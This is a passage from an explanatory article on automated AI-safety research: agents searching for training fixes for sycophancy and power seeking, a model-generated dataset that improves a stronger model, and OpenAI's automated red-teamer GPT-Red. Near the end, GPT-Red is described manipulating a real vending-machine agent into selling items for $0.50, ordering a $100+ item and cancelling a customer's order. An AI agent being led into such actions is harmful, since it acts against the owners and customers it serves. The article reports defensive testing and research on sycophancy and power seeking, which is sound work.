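The agents also converged on a few ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used direct preference optimisation or something similar. SOAR's generators had kept nearly all their variety under a measured-gain reward, but the agents' convergence shows that such a reward doesn't guarantee variety. The shared leaderboard probably contributed to the convergence by encouraging agents to copy whatever was winning.

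This kind of narrowing may do less harm than narrowing in attacks, because one good training method can fix many weaknesses, while an attacker that repeats one trick tests only one. When the researchers accepted only unusual methods, the scores matched or beat the ordinary search. In Petri tests, however, the winning method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### How much the examples contributed

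An adversarial generator controls only the examples, whereas these agents could change the whole training method. To separate the effects of data and method, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions. When agents could use any permitted data but only ordinary supervised training, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions on the method. In this case, better examples could do little without a better training method. Each condition had only one run on one small model, but the differences are large.

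Examples fared better in an experiment with a much stronger model. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers used Petri to score the results on all ten behaviours, and rejected any dataset that significantly worsened any of them, increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested.

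After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Of the safety experiments here, this comes closest to rewarding a generator for measured gain, and it suggests the approach can work on a leading model. But 65% is the score Sonnet was trying to raise, not the result of a separate test. Chen and colleagues caution that the score covers only ten behaviours and doesn't measure the model's overall alignment.

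### Failures that have no benchmark yet

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. GPT-Red needs a goal and a judge, but no examples of working attacks. OpenAI tried it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

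Failures found this way can become benchmarks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attack that OpenAI had not known about, and Wallace and colleagues built a test from examples of it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the attacks in the test, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. A system like Chen and colleagues' could have used that test as a target, but only after an attacker had found this class of attack.
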